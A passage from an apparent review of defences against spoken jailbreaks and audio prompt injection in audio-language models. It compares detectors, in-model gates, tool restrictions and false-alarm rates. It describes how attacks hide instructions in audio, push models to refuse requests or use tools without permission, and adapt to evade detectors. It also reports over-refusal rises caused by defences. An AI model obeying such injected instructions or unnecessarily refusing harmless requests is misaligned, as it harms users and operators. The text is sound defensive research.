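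In a held-out test, the defender trains the detector on the 800 clips from four kinds of attack, tests it on the 200 clips from the fifth, and repeats this until each kind has been left out once. The amount of data is the same, but only this test resembles the arrival of a new attack. The average of the five results estimates how well the detector would do on a typical new attack. The worst result also matters, because attackers tend to use the attacks that work.

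A detector can also score well on a random split by using shortcuts. If the same actors, microphones or speech synthesiser produced the attacks in both the training and test sets, the detector may learn to recognise those instead of the attack. It may also learn to recognise specific requests that appear in both sets in different voices.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the guard model VoiceShield, using a collection of 6,310 English clips, 2,000 of them attacks. Security researchers wrote the attacks, and professional voice actors recorded them in studios. The team split the clips so that each part had the same share of attacks, but did not hold out any kind of attack for testing. The final model trained on 5,363 clips, including 1,700 attacks.

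On the remaining 947 clips, VoiceShield caught 293 of 300 attacks and wrongly flagged one of 647 harmless clips. Of the seven missed attacks, four had background noise, two were very short, and one used a pattern missing from the training data. One clip is too few to estimate a detection rate for new attacks, but Ranjan and colleagues write that the model has "no inherent capability to detect entirely novel attack patterns".

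### VoiceShield outside its own test

Feng and colleagues put the same guard in front of ten large audio-language models and used their own requests, voices and attacks. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Attack | No guard | VoiceShield |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (harmful request asked plainly) | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Written jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Request inside a role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% |
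| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| Varied voices and languages, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% |
| Varied sound processing, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% |

VoiceShield's training data help to explain this pattern. Many of its attacks tell an assistant to ignore its instructions, claim to come from a system administrator, or ask for passwords and keys. Feng and colleagues' written jailbreaks use similar language, including orders to override earlier instructions and not to refuse. The guard therefore did best on the attacks worded most like its training data. When the same harmful requests came without that wording, it prevented only about 38% of the harmful answers, so it seems to be better at detecting jailbreak language than harm in the request itself.

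The result for varied voices is harder to interpret because the attack changed several things at once. Its 2,000 clips were in ten languages, and only 283 were in English, the one language in VoiceShield's training data. The requests also lacked the jailbreak wording that the guard detects best.

The 20 tries also make the guard's task harder, because it has to stop every version that would have worked. If five versions of a request would work and the guard has an independent 40% chance of catching each, it stops all five only about 1% of the time. So these figures don't show that an unusual tone of voice is enough to get past VoiceShield. Testing that would require English clips and one try per request.

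VoiceShield also did worse on harmless requests than its own test suggested. Refusals rose from 17% to 31% on average, and the increase ranged from 9 to 17 points across the ten models.

The choice of harmless requests probably explains much of the difference. Ranjan and colleagues used requests for the weather, a timer or a joke, while Feng and colleagues' harmless requests could mention drugs, violence or fraud. A guard trained to distinguish setting timers from stealing passwords has had little training on harmless requests that mention such topics.

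### A gate inside the model

Unlike VoiceShield, *AEGIS* relies on the main model's own activations. Its developers first tested whether the activations of six large audio-language models reveal that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. For each model, they collected harmful requests that had produced unsafe answers and harmless requests that had produced safe ones, then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell the two apart. The classifiers did increasingly well in the middle and later layers, so the activations did contain information about harm, but the probability that the model would begin a refusal stayed close to zero.

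AEGIS leaves the model's original weights alone and adds two parts:

1. A gate reads one middle layer once the whole request has gone in. It is a small neural network whose output, *g*, is a risk score between 0 and 1. The developers choose the layer separately for each model.
2. Adapters in the later layers push the activations towards refusal. They switch on only when the risk score passes a threshold.

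The adapters change the activations *h* of each later layer as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\, g\, B(A(h))$$

Here *A* compresses the activations into a few numbers, *B* expands them again, and α sets the strength of the push, which increases with the risk score. Once the adapters are on, the software raises α in steps until the model meets a preset criterion for refusal.

The gate and adapters train together on this loss:

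$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\mathrm{BCE}(g,z)+0.01\,g$$

The first term is small when the model gives the desired response. The second, called binary cross-entropy, is small when *g* is close to *z*, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The third discourages the gate from opening unnecessarily.

The attacks came from three benchmarks: 1,490 samples from AJailBench, 946 from JALMBench and 1,364 from SACRED-Bench. In one test, the developers included part of a benchmark in the training data and tested on the rest. In a second test, they left out a whole benchmark and trained on the other two, so 2,310 to 2,854 attack samples were available, depending on the benchmark left out.

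Without AEGIS, a judging model rated 17.9% of the answers unsafe, averaged over the six models and three benchmarks. That fell to 0.4% when the benchmark was in the training data and 2.6% when it was held out. The averages hide large differences:

| Model and benchmark | No defence | Benchmark in training | Benchmark held out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voxtral Small, JALMBench | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.2% |
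| Voxtral Small, AJailBench | 18.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| Voxtral Small, SACRED-Bench | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, JALMBench | 16.9% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Ultravox v0.5, AJailBench | 7.2% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, JALMBench | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4, SACRED-Bench | 46.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

AEGIS removed 97% of Voxtral's unsafe answers on JALMBench when it had trained on that benchmark, but only 42% when it hadn't. Voxtral's results on JALMBench and AJailBench account for about half of the 2.6% average. AEGIS did very well on most other combinations of model and benchmark, so a developer who tested only Qwen2-Audio would have had no warning of Voxtral's result.

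The JALMBench samples come from two subsets, and AEGIS reports only their combined results. One subset, with 246 clips, supplied the unfamiliar attack that SALMONN-Guard stopped every time in tests by Yang and colleagues. Voxtral's poor results may therefore come mainly from the other subset, but the two defences and their underlying models differ too much for us to be sure.

Leaving out a benchmark is also a weaker test than leaving out a kind of attack. JALMBench and AJailBench both draw on written jailbreaks, so when the developers left one out, the other could still supply similar requests and methods. The rate for a new kind of attack may well be above 2.6%.

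SACRED-Bench, whose samples here hide harmful requests in conversations between several speakers, differs more from the other two. AEGIS did very well on it without training on it. Some of that success may come from refusing more requests in general, at least with Phi-4, whose over-refusal rose by 9.9 percentage points in the held-out tests and 2.4 when all the benchmarks were available.

AEGIS measured over-refusal with a spoken version of XSTest, a set of questions that tests for exaggerated caution. The average rate rose by 6.3 points, from about 17% to 23%, when the benchmark was included in training. Voxtral's rate more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%, and Gemma's nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%, though AEGIS calls the average rise marginal. On Qwen2-Audio, adapters that were always on gave similar protection to the gated version but raised over-refusal by 21.9 points instead of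 5.3.

All these attacks came from existing benchmarks, and none was designed to get past the gate.

### The kind of attack matters more than the exact method

A defence called ALMGuard shows more clearly which attacks resemble each other. It adds the same faint pattern to every input, in a few frequency bands, to make the model more likely to refuse a jailbreak. Although it isn't a detector, it faces the same problem with unfamiliar attacks, because its developers compute the pattern from a small set of known ones.

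*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) builds a defense from 50 spoken harmful requests and three attack methods, then tests it on those methods and three others. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four models.

| Attack | Used to build ALMGuard | No defence | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Computed noise after the request | Yes | 53.5% | 4.6% |
| Computed noise over the request | Yes | 68.5% | 7.8% |
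| Repeated rewording by a language model | Yes | 39.1% | 26.3% |
| Computed noise, another method | No | 29.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmful examples before the request | No | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Persuasive rewording | No | 41.2% | 36.0% |

ALMGuard stopped nearly all the attacks that used computed noise, including the unfamiliar one. It was much less effective against attacks that changed the words, even the one it had been built on, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain its poor result on persuasive rewording. Adding a pattern to the sound may not work well when the problem is the meaning of the request.

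*AEGIS* supports the same conclusion. Its developers retrained ALMGuard on their own data, mostly jailbreaks that depend on what people say, and tested it on Qwen2-Audio. ALMGuard gave no protection on any of the three benchmarks, and on JALMBench the share of unsafe answers rose from 16.7% to 22.7%.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that protection should extend to unseen attacks. For a given pattern δ, let $\widehat R$ be the average safety loss on the training attacks, which is low when the model refuses, and let *R* be the average on the attacks it will meet in use. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − α,

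$$R(\delta)\le \widehat R(\delta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. If the 50 requests and three methods give 150 examples, the last term is 0.11 at 95% confidence. That sounds reassuring, but the formula assumes that the training examples are an independent random sample of the attacks the model will meet. A new kind of attack breaks that assumption. The formula also applies to a pattern chosen before anyone looks at the examples, whereas Jin and colleagues computed theirs from them.

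A good score on a random split has the same limitation. It is evidence about more attacks from the same source.

### Drawing a boundary around genuine speech

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* proposes CODA-OCC, a one-class classifier for speaker verification. It trains only on genuine speech to avoid learning the peculiarities of known attacks, so all attacks are unfamiliar to it.

A pre-trained speech model turns each clip *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), which can be treated as a point in space. Training then looks for a small sphere, with centre *c* and radius *R*, that contains most of the genuine clips:

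$$\min_{R,c}\; R^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\ \|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2-R^2\}$$

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalizes each genuine clip that falls outside it. The detector flags any new clip outside the sphere.

Attack data probably still had a small role. The developers kept the version of the detector with the lowest equal error rate on a validation set, and used the same set to choose the threshold. Calculating an equal error rate requires attacks, so the validation set presumably contained some. Attacks used this way help to choose between finished detectors but don't shape the sphere, so a detector has much less opportunity to memorise them than if it were trained on them.

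The developers also built a collection of attacks, AdvSV 2.0, with 629,735 clips totaling about 800 hours. They computed the attacks against four speaker verifiers, singly and in groups. They then played about 93% of the clips through one of three loudspeakers and recorded them on one of three phones, as an attacker might. The test used 547,264 of these clips and 123,817 genuine ones.

The genuine speech came from audiobooks and YouTube. The table compares the plain sphere with three improved versions and an earlier detector that rebuilds the sound and checks whether the verifier's score changes.

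| Detector | Equal error rate | AUC | False alarms, audiobooks | False alarms, YouTube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier detector | 19.8% | 0.90 | 5.2% | 17.3% |
| Plain sphere | 37.4% | 0.67 | 8.0% | 65.7% |
| A sphere for each layer | 18.1% | 0.88 | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| Aligned collections | 13.5% | 0.93 | 5.0% | 20.9% |
| CODA-OCC (both changes) | 11.2% | 0.95 | 2.6% | 19.9% |

The plain sphere, trained only on audiobooks, flagged two-thirds of the genuine YouTube clips. Unfamiliar genuine speech was at least as much of a problem for it as unfamiliar attacks. Adding YouTube speech to the ordinary training data lowered the equal error rate only slightly, to 30.7%.

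Two other changes worked better. The first gives each layer of the speech model its own sphere and keeps the spheres' centres apart, because different layers hold different information about sound and words. The second fits one sphere to the audiobooks and another to the YouTube clips, then pulls the two spheres together so that the detector treats both kinds of clip as normal. With both changes, CODA-OCC missed 11.2% of attacks and flagged 11.3% of genuine clips.

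These results are less informative about new attacks than the size of the collection suggests. All the attacks use versions of the same search method, so the test provides little evidence about other ways of changing a voice. Most attacks had also passed through a loudspeaker and a phone, while the genuine clips came straight from their collections, so the detector may have learned to detect the replay as well as, or instead of, the attacker's changes. Genuine speech replayed through the same equipment would have helped to separate these effects.

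CODA-OCC also didn't train a detector on both attacks and genuine speech for comparison, so its results don't test its argument that such detectors overfit to known attacks. The argument is plausible, and VoiceShield's results are consistent with it.

### Learning from one example

In held-out tests, the detector is not updated to handle the new attack. In practice, a defender who notices a new attack can update the detector, so it is important to know how many examples of the attack the update needs.

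*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well detectors built on a few known attacks handle unfamiliar ones, using written jailbreaks. The researchers gave a defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. For each example, a language model summarised how it worked and wrote about 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful aims. The researchers then trained a guard model on these attacks and on ordinary user requests, and set its threshold so that the refusal rate stayed the same.

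The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three protected models. For variants that the defender hadn't seen, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. For example, if the observed attack hid a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher, the variant might use Morse code.

Much of the improvement came from the generated attacks. The average attack success rate over both tests was 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% when it trained with 1,000 generated attacks per strategy. A defence that needs less compute, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also worked well on the observed strategies, but its performance fell more on the variants.

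This is strong evidence that a defender doesn't need to wait for an attack to become common, since one example can be enough. But the experiment tested only variants of strategies the defender had already seen, not wholly new ones. Peng and colleagues also assumed that somebody could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They think the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because defenders then have time to react. It helps little if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

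*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which also works on text, tries to find new attacks automatically through anomaly detection. It measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from familiar prompts and trains the guard on those that are far enough away, so that it can block similar attacks later. A new jailbreak that is close to familiar prompts would not trigger an update.

No comparable experiment with audio jailbreaks seems to exist yet. The method should work fairly easily for a jailbreak that depends on its wording, because a language model could write variants and a speech synthesiser could read them aloud. Variants of a waveform attack would be harder to make, because noise computed for one recording may have no effect when added to another. The defender might have to work out how the attacker made the noise before generating more.

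The closest audio evidence comes from retraining synthetic-voice detectors on four or eight hours of new fakes. That is a modest amount to generate in a laboratory, but far more than the single example Peng and colleagues needed for text.

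## New attacks and attackers who adapt

Updating a detector takes at least one example of the new attack, so at first users have only existing defences. A 2026 study introduced a new attack on large audio-language models and measured how well such defences work against it.

### Defences on the day an attack appears

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) describes attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in audio that a user gives to an assistant, such as a meeting recording to summarise. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. Average success rates were between 79% and 96% across 13 undefended models. The attacks made models do things ranging from refusing ordinary requests to using tools without permission.

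Nobody had designed a defence against this attack, so the team adapted four existing ones and built a fifth.

| Defence | Trained on samples of the attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Example attacks in the prompt | No | Success fell by less than 7 points for most behaviours |
| Model checks its own answer | No | 28% caught, 4% false alarms |
| Masking parts of the audio | No | AUC 0.71 to 0.85 |
| WaveGuard's distortions | No | AUC below 0.6 |
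| Classifier of attention patterns | Yes | Precision 0.98, recall 0.93 |

The first defence warned the model about injections and showed it normal and injected examples. It made a larger difference only when the attacker wanted the model to refuse requests or pass on a phishing link. The team had computed the attack audio for the undefended model, so the attacks weren't adapted to the warning. Prompts can work better against other attacks. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a cautious instruction cut the success rate of jailbreaks with varied voices from 45.8% to 9.8%, but the model then refused nearly half of harmless requests.

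In the second defence, the model checked whether its answer was consistent with the user's original instruction. This almost never worked when the attack made the model refuse a request or deny hearing the audio, because such answers still seem to address what the user asked. It worked better when the answer was openly malicious.

The third defence hides some of the audio and measures how much the model's output changes. If the model gives the possible next words probabilities $p_i$ before masking and $q_i$ afterwards, the change is:

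$$D=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose there are only two possible words. If the probability of the first drops from 90% to 85%, *D* is about 0.02, and if it drops to 60%, *D* is about 0.54. The score needs no examples of attacks, so a defender could have used it on the first day. But even with the best setting, the equal error rate was 21%.

WaveGuard, which checks whether mild distortion changes a transcript, had done very well against older attacks on speech recognisers, but here it was little better than guessing. A conversational model answers the audio instead of transcribing it, so Chen and colleagues had to replace WaveGuard's comparison of transcripts with the score above. Because the attack, the model and the score had all changed, it isn't clear which of them caused the failure.

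The classifier of attention patterns did far better. It detected 93% of attacks, and 98% of the clips it flagged were attacks. If the test had equal numbers of attacks and normal clips, its false alarm rate was about 2%.

The best detector was therefore the one trained on samples of the attack. This fits the view that defences must follow attacks, although those samples came from the researchers who invented the attack, not from real incidents.

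The classifier also used both attack samples and the model's attention weights, while the other detectors in the comparison used neither. An anomaly detector fitted only to the attention patterns of normal audio would help to separate the effects of these two advantages, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to evade it. When Chen and colleagues adapted their attack to avoid the attention classifier, the classifier's recall fell from 0.93 to 0.69 and its precision from 0.98 to 0.90. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

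Adapting helps the attacker overall, even though the adapted attack fools the model less often. Suppose the original attack fools the model 90% of the time and the detector misses 7% of attempts, whether or not they would have fooled the model. About 6% of attempts then succeed. If the adapted attack fools the model 80% of the time and the detector misses 31% of attempts, about 25% succeed. Retraining the classifier on adapted samples might not fully restore its accuracy, because those samples' attention patterns overlapped more with those of normal audio.

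Sceptics expect this to happen to any fixed detector. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads a system's responses and revises each attempt can learn where the defence is weak. A test set of old attacks doesn't include revisions made in response to the system being tested.

Past results give sceptics good reason for concern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detectors and found altered images much harder to detect than researchers had believed. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know about them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers defeated 12 recent defences for text models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates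 near zero for the majority. Sceptics conclude that builders should assume some attacks will get through, and therefore limit what audio input can trigger.

An attacker can have full access to a model without knowing how it is defended, but papers sometimes treat the two as the same. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) identify the units inside a model that react most to an attacker's noise and replace their activations with those from a clean version of the clip. The defence stopped up to 99% of attacks, and they argue that it works even against an attacker who can use the model's weights to compute the noise.

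But Djanibekov and colleagues computed the attacks on the undefended model, without taking the replacement step into account. In the safety tests, they also took the clean activations from the original recording, which a real system wouldn't have. It would have to estimate the clean activations with noise-removal software, as they did when they tested the defence on harmless audio.

Adversarial training is easier to test fairly against attackers who adapt. The defence is in the model's weights, so an attacker who uses those weights to compute changes to the audio automatically takes it into account. Alexos et al. and Huang et al. ran such tests, and their trained models kept a substantial part of their protection. To test a separate detector, such as the gate in *AEGIS*, researchers have to design an attack meant to fool both the model and the detector, and many never design one.

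### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial inputs and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks when the attacker's changes are small. Rejecting a suspicious clip may therefore be nearly as hard as working out what the speaker really said, though it seems easier.

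A voice-controlled door lock could recognise the commands "lock" and "unlock" and also be able to reject a clip. We measure how much an attacker has changed a recording as a distance. The lock is robust at distance 10 if it recognises the right command in the unaltered clip and, for every altered version up to 10 units away, either recognises that command or rejects the clip.

Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a recogniser that gives the right command, without rejecting anything, for every change up to distance 5:

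1. Run the detector on the clip. If it accepts the clip, use the command it recognises.
2. If it rejects the clip, search every possible clip within 5 units for one that it accepts, and use the command for that clip.

Suppose somebody says "lock" and an attacker moves the recording 4 units away. The detector rejects the altered clip, so the search begins. It is certain to find an acceptable clip, because the original is within 5 units and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different clip first, but that clip can't be far from the original. If *x* is the original, $\hat x$ the altered clip and *x′* the clip that the search finds, then:

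$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\; 5+5\;=\;10$$

The detector never accepts a clip within 10 units of the original while getting its command wrong, so the answer must be "lock". If the detector is robust for 90% of normal clips, the new recogniser is robust for at least 90% too. By the same logic, an error-correcting code that can detect ten errors can correct five.

The search would be far too slow for a real lock. But it requires no extra training data, and work by Schmidt and colleagues, among others, suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim to detect attacks at distance 10 deserves as much scepticism as a claim to classify them correctly at distance 5.

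He applied this check to 14 published detectors for altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that had been built. One detector, for example, reportedly had 75% accuracy under attack, while the best classifier reached only 30% against changes half as large. In most of the 14 papers, the researchers tested a fixed set of attacks and assumed that the result applied to all attacks. Researchers later broke several of these detectors.

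Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. The best such detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% under attack, and the best classifier had 39% at half the distance.

Detection may still work despite the theorem, because a detector can handle changes twice as large as a classifier can, and a fast detector might exist even where no fast classifier does. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at distance 5 can be turned into a slow detector robust at distance 10, although this detector may reject some normal clips.

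The proof also assumes that each input has one correct label and that a distance metric measures the attacker's changes. These assumptions fit a faint hiss aimed at a speaker verifier or a command recogniser. They are harder to apply to a persuasive story, because a small change in wording can change what the user is asking for. The theorem also allows the attacker any change within the limit. An attacker who sends commands by ultrasound has less freedom, so detectors such as MicGuard may be harder to evade than the theorem implies.

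### What adaptation costs the attacker

A defence that attackers can beat may still be useful if beating it takes more effort or makes the attack easier to notice. Peri and colleagues measured this for their defence, which adds random noise to incoming speech. The table shows results for one of their models. The last column gives the ratio of the speech's energy to the energy of the attacker's change, so a lower ratio means a more audible attack.

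| Attack | Noise defence | Attack success rate | Speech energy to attack energy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | No | 90.9% | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Original | Yes | 2.5% | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Adapted to the noise | Yes | 68.2% | about 10 to 1 |

A test with only the original attack would have suggested that the noise nearly solved the problem. The adaptive attacker succeeded in more than two-thirds of cases, but needed a change with about 100,000 times as much energy. The search also took longer. After 50 steps, about 60% of attacks worked against the defended model, compared with about 80% against the undefended one. Peri and colleagues stopped at 100 steps and noted that an attacker with a larger budget could do better.

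The extra noise can expose a prompt injection, because the user may hear a loud disturbance in a podcast and become suspicious. It matters less in a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user. A loud change might still help a second detector catch the attack, though Peri and colleagues didn't test that.

The defence also makes models work less well for honest users. In Peri and colleagues' tests on three models, even noise quieter than in the adaptive test reduced the share of helpful answers by 7 to 12 percentage points. When Djanibekov and colleagues tried random noise on Qwen2-Audio, its word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.6% to between 7% and 28%, depending on the strength of the noise.

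Some kinds of adaptation take little time. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it took 3.3 seconds to synthesise an ordinary harmful request, get an answer and judge whether the attack had worked, so 20 tries would take just over a minute. A defence that only forces an attacker to try again is weak unless the operator also limits repeated attempts.

Early attackers may not adapt. Chen and colleagues released their code publicly, and someone who wants quick results might just run it. Those attacks would be much like the attention classifier's training samples, so its detection rate might be closer to 93% than 69%. This is a good reason to build detectors for published attacks promptly, even if skilled attackers will eventually evade them. But this assumes that early attackers will reuse published code, which is a guess, and a single determined attacker could make a prompt injection recording that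 many people will play.

### Limiting what audio can trigger

Chen and colleagues attacked commercial systems including Microsoft's voice agent. In a statement quoted in Jon Christian's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Microsoft responded that the study had tested the model through direct interactions, while in practice developers often build models into applications and can add further layers of protection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, since they tested standalone models and a few simple voice agents without the platforms or devices around them.

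This is a fair criticism of the study, but the statement includes no evidence that those layers would have stopped the attack. The layers also protect users only if developers add them. Several layers can work much better than one if they fail for different reasons. For example, three independent checks that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss only 2.7%. But if all three rely on the same clue, an attacker may get past them all by removing it.

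Limiting the assistant's actions is a particularly useful layer of defence because it can work even when an attack has completely fooled the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a meeting, and the recording contains a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts. Summarising a meeting doesn't require email, so the software can withhold the email tool during this task. The assistant then can't send the emails, whether or not a detector flags the instruction.

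*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in audio-based agents, describes several such systems. MiniScope grants only the permissions that the current task needs. IPIGuard plans which tools to use before the agent reads any untrusted content, then restricts the agent to that plan. VIGIL lets the agent consider new information from its tools but checks any resulting action against the user's intention before the agent carries it out.

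These systems need to identify which instructions came from the user. This is fairly simple when the user types a request and uploads a recording, but harder when a voice assistant picks up its owner and a television through the same microphone. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested a prototype that separates overlapping sounds and checks whether they are consistent. The prototype reduced attack success more than warnings in the prompt did, but raised more false alarms when many people were speaking. The paper recommends combining such checks with user confirmation and training models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others.

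Confirmation works best through a channel that the audio can't control. An assistant could ask its owner to approve a payment on a phone screen. A spoken "yes" would be less secure, because an attacker's recording could supply that too. NIST's ban on voice comparison for authentication similarly prevents a convincing voice from opening an account by itself.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre sides with the sceptics in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). It calls language models "inherently confusable" and warns that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, so developers have to manage it through careful design, especially when a model can use tools. The Record, a security news site, reported that this might mean restricting what such systems are used for. The centre's post mentions a proposed solution whose author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities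 of AI agents".

How much usefulness an assistant loses when its access is restricted depends on its task. An assistant that only summarises recordings is nearly as useful without access to email, but one that answers voice messages can't do its job without some way to reply. A developer could let it draft replies and require the user to approve each one, though this would be less convenient.

Tool restrictions also do not stop some attacks. An injected instruction can still make the assistant give false information, include a phishing link in its answer or refuse to help. The restrictions do not stop a jailbreak whose goal is a harmful answer either, because the assistant needs no tool to give one.

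## False alarms while attacks are rare

A developer who restricts an assistant's tools may still want a detector. The detector has to check all the input the service receives, and nearly all of it is harmless while attacks are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks.

### From a balanced test to a million clips

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

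$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here π is the prevalence of attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all clips that are attacks and set off the alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but set it off.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* reports that a model checking its own answers detects 28% of attacks and wrongly flags 4% of normal clips. In a test with 100 attacks and 100 normal clips, it would raise 28 true alarms and four false ones, so 88% of its alarms would be real.

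Now suppose a service receives a million clips, 100 of them attacks. The detector still catches 28 attacks, but it also flags 4% of the other 999,900 clips, which is 39,996 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,430 is real. Reviewing every alarm for one minute would take 667 hours, and the other 72 attacks would get through.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 28 false alarms. Its false alarm rate would have to be 28 in 999,900, or about 1 in 36,000, which is over 1,400 times lower than 4%. Even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000.

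The table applies the same calculation to three stronger detectors: NormDetect, which Li and colleagues built to detect inaudible commands; MicGuard, from Liu and colleagues; and VoiceShield, a guard model tested by its own developers.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real, balanced test | Alarms that are real, 100 attacks in a million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model checks its own answer | 28% | 4% | 88% | 0.07% |
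| NormDetect | 97.8% | 2.23% | 98% | 0.4% |
| MicGuard | 99.4% | 0.90% | 99% | 1.1% |
| VoiceShield | 97.7% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 5.9% |

VoiceShield's figure is also very uncertain, because it is based on one false alarm in 647 harmless clips. That result is compatible with about 40 to 8,600 false alarms per million, so the share of alarms that are real could be as high as 70% or as low as 1%.

Dividing real alarms by false ones gives a simpler version of the rule:

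$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Doubling the detection rate helps exactly as much as halving the false alarm rate. But a detection rate of 28% can't quadruple without exceeding 100%, while a false alarm rate of 4% could fall a thousandfold, so most of the possible improvement comes from reducing false alarms.

How common attacks are can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, compared a single detector with a combination of several. The combination had looked better in the main test, but its false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's.

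### Lessons from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers encountered this problem decades ago with intrusion detection, which searches computer records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million show signs of an attack. If a detector flagged all 20 and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms.

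He considered even an equal mix of real and false alarms generous. Nobody had run experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

When Axelsson compared published detectors with his target, the anomaly detectors all had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, though a few other detectors came close to the target. He also found it odd that, in a large test for the US military, detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but false alarms didn't rise. He suspected that the testers had changed the attacks but not the ordinary traffic, which would favour detectors that treat only a narrow range of traffic as normal. An audio test has the same weakness if it holds out a kind of attack but takes all its normal speech from one collection.

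In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) examined why operators rarely used anomaly detection despite extensive research on it. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the enormous variety of normal network traffic, a shortage of training data, and the difficulty of running sound tests and of turning "this is unusual" into something an operator can act on.

Most of these reasons apply to audio. Recordings of speech vary with the speaker's accent, the room, the microphone and background sound. An operator told only that a clip is unusual can't tell whether to suspect an attack or a broken headset. Testing is also hard because there is little evidence of what real attackers send. The shortage of training data is less serious, since developers can download large collections of speech, although audiobooks are a poor substitute for recordings of people shouting to a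 smart speaker from across a room.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's task narrow and to understand the threat before choosing a method. MicGuard fits that advice because it targets a few kinds of signal whose traces have a known physical cause. A detector meant to flag anything odd in any recording is much more like the systems that were never used outside the laboratory.

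### Ordinary speech that sets off alarms

Most measurements of false alarms on difficult speech come from detectors of synthetic voices. They show how badly a detector can misclassify genuine speech, but detectors of adversarial audio may perform differently on the same speech.

*DeePen* (2025) tested six such detectors on genuine speech from the 2019 ASVspoof contest. They wrongly flagged 0% to 8% of the original clips, 7% to 53% with background noise added, and 36% to 78% with music added. Even if only one clip in 100 had background music, the best of these detectors would raise about 3,600 false alarms per million clips from those alone.

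Cleaning up audio can increase false alarms. *AUDDT* (2025), a set of tests for these detectors, reports that one detector flagged 82% of genuine speech as fake after speech-enhancement software had processed it. The software leaves traces in the audio, which the detector mistook for signs of a fake. Detectors could therefore be more likely to flag callers whose phones remove background noise.

A file's format may also cause false alarms. The system in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) made no errors on a contest's public set of genuine recordings, then flagged 11.25% of a hidden set. Its developers suspect a rule they had added, which labelled any file not stored at 16,000 samples a second as fake. They couldn't confirm this because they didn't know the hidden files' sampling rates.

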